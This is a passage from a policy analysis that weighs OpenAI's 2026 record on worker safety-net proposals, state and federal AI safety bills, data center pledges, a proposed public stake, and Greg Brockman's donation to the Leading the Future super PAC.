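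The agenda leaves out worker voice and the four-day week. It supports incentives to use registered apprentices and project labor agreements, which set pay and conditions for everyone on a building project. These policies would help people who build data centers, but they wouldn't help a bookkeeper who loses a job to AI.

Congress already had two bills on portable benefits, and OpenAI could have supported either one or explained what it would change. OpenAI might reply that the agenda isn't exhaustive and that there was more to endorse on safety because those bills were further along, which explains some of the difference.

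### More progress on safety and data centers

OpenAI made its firmest requests to lawmakers in the autumn, and they concerned AI safety rather than benefits. In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules for the most capable AI systems in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting the governor's decision. The bills covered independent safety assessors, AI auditors, protections for children and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

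Lehane said OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills but reconsidered after AI capabilities jumped. This is a good example of follow-through, because the company named particular bills and publicly changed its position on them. Lehane's list did not include California's two bills on AI in firing and mass layoffs, which became law later that month.

On 5 November OpenAI introduced promises to local communities and a policy blueprint on data centers in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that the company repeated a January pledge to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also promised to cut their power use when demand is high and to publish building plans and noise estimates before construction starts. OpenAI wants lawmakers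 to require developers to cover their electricity costs and to limit secret agreements with local officials.

The April paper's idea that data centers should pay their own way on energy has become both a company promise and a request for legislation. OpenAI could do the same with efficiency dividends, for example by running a 32-hour-week trial with its own staff, publishing the results and then asking Congress to fund trials elsewhere.

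The announcement came two days after voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. OpenAI claims it was working on the pledges before the vote, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. That is plausible, given the January promise and the amount of detail in the pledges. Even so, opposition to data centers had been growing all year and directly threatened OpenAI's plans to build more. Displaced workers have no comparable way to disrupt the company's business.

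Lehane returned to the wider social contract on 4 November in *2028* (Lehane, 2026), a personal essay about the next presidential election. He compares that election to the one in 1932, which led to the New Deal. He wants candidates to promise Americans more power over their own lives, and he thinks access to AI will do more to give them that power than protection from AI will.

This emphasis fits the June agenda, where access to AI has firmer support than income for people who lose work to it. If Congress left the safety net to the president elected in November 2028, workers displaced in 2027 and 2028 would have to rely on the existing system. That president would take office in January 2029, almost three years after the April paper.

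### Talks about a public stake in AI companies

The Public Wealth Fund has attracted more attention from the White House than most of OpenAI's ideas for workers. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that President Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans shares in them. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM but had no legal mechanism for a public stake in companies like OpenAI.

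Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI offered to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its own shares to start the fund, in talks with White House officials that had lasted more than a year. If the report is right, OpenAI has made a much more concrete offer in private than in its June agenda.

At a valuation of $850 billion, the donated shares would be worth between $8.5 billion and $42.5 billion. A fund that paid out 4 percent a year could give each of 260 million adults $1.31 to $6.54 annually. The payments would grow if other companies contributed or OpenAI's value rose, but they could not replace a lost wage. A donation would still cost OpenAI's owners something, unlike most of the worker proposals so far.

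The talks don't count as an enacted policy, and Congress would probably still have to settle how the fund worked.

### The money behind Leading the Future

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC. That is 25 times the cash OpenAI awarded to all 14 of its policy grant projects. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to candidates.

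Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the group campaigned against candidates who favored stricter AI regulation or limits on new data centers.

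Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

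OpenAI's agenda that month supported the RAISE Act, although the company's president had helped fund a campaign against one of the law's authors. Like the super PAC, OpenAI would let federal rules override state ones on the most serious safety risks, but only once Congress had passed a comprehensive safety framework.

The spending had little visible success in the general election. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most that groups linked to Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who then lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

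In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI," the company wrote. It also denied directing Leading the Future or having any view into the group's operations.

In April, Fortune reported that Lehane was considered a force behind the super PAC efforts. OpenAI's statement leaves his role unclear, because it allows employees to advise political groups in their own time but names only the Brockmans.

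Some OpenAI employees objected to the donation, which they saw as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that around ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. The super PAC had expected another $25 million. In July a group of employees pledged more than $200,000 to a rival committee, the Guardrails Alliance, which credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's decision. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, also uses internal messages to describe employee pressure.

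Leading the Future campaigned on AI regulation, not unemployment insurance or portable benefits, so its spending is weak evidence about whether OpenAI wants those programs. The spending does show that people close to the company could put large sums behind a policy they cared about.

### Whether the paper was meant to delay regulation

The harshest judgment Fortune collected in April came from Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He argued that the ideas would change society fundamentally and need a great deal of political work, and that they would not simply emerge as an alternative to regulation. On that reading, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." He suggested that the AI industry instead use its political money and lobbying skills to advance the agenda.

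OpenAI's later actions fit only part of this criticism. A company that wanted no regulation would be unlikely to call for mandatory federal safety rules and endorse four state bills. But the September campaign can't prove what OpenAI intended in April, and AI capabilities jumped in between. Leicht's criticism has held up better on support for workers, because OpenAI has not put comparable effort behind a bill that would pay for it.

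Soribel Feliz, a former technology adviser in the U.S. Senate, credited OpenAI with admitting that institutions and safety nets were falling behind. But she had heard most of the ideas at nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. She saw the problem as "the gap between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms to achieve them." The grants could begin to close that gap if, for example, the Progressive Policy Institute designs a benefits system in enough detail for Congress to write it into a bill.

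Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out." She didn't think this was a reason to dismiss the paper, and she agreed that governments were behind, but she thought the company that started the discussion shouldn't also finish it. When it announced the grants, OpenAI likewise wrote that technology companies should not make these choices alone. Other funders could pay for research on the proposals that OpenAI's grants left out, such as worker voice.

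Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, considered the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier documents, which he found vaguer. He liked its suggestions on auditing, incident reporting and limits on how governments use AI. Calvin accuses OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken a California safety law. He hoped the paper would lead to more constructive engagement and an end to attacks on politicians like Bores. OpenAI has since moved toward such engagement on safety, and Brockman has stopped giving to the group that attacked Bores.

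OpenAI asks people to judge its views by what it does and says in public. This is reasonable and doesn't require guessing at motives. By that standard, OpenAI deserves credit for the grants and the safety endorsements, but portable benefits and adaptive safety nets count as ideas it is studying until it supports a way to enact them.

### What lawmakers have done since April

*Getting to all-of-the-above*, published in June 2026 by the Washington think tank Brookings, groups the ways lawmakers can respond to AI's effects on jobs into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Going by the ordinary meaning of those words, unemployment insurance is a buffer because it softens the loss of a job, help moving into nursing is a shift, and a rule against firing decisions made by software alone is closer to a brake.

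States have been most active on workplace rules, with two new laws in California and one that took effect in Connecticut. Georgia and Louisiana also joined the states with portable benefits laws. None of this shows that OpenAI's paper had influence, since delivery companies and free-market groups had been promoting portable accounts for years and unions had been campaigning for workplace rules.

Buffers depend much more on Congress because they are expensive. Senators introduced the Workforce Transparency Act in April and Wyden's unemployment insurance bill in October, but neither had become law by early December. If they lapse when this Congress ends in January, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

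The next Congress may be more willing to expand the safety net, because Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November. They could change taxes and unemployment benefits with a simple majority in the Senate through budget reconciliation. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

A new version of Wyden's bill would give OpenAI an early chance to go further than it has so far. The bill would repair unemployment insurance, the first step in OpenAI's own safety-net proposal. OpenAI could endorse the bill, or explain which benefit level, tax or eligibility rule it would change, without waiting for its grant recipients to finish.
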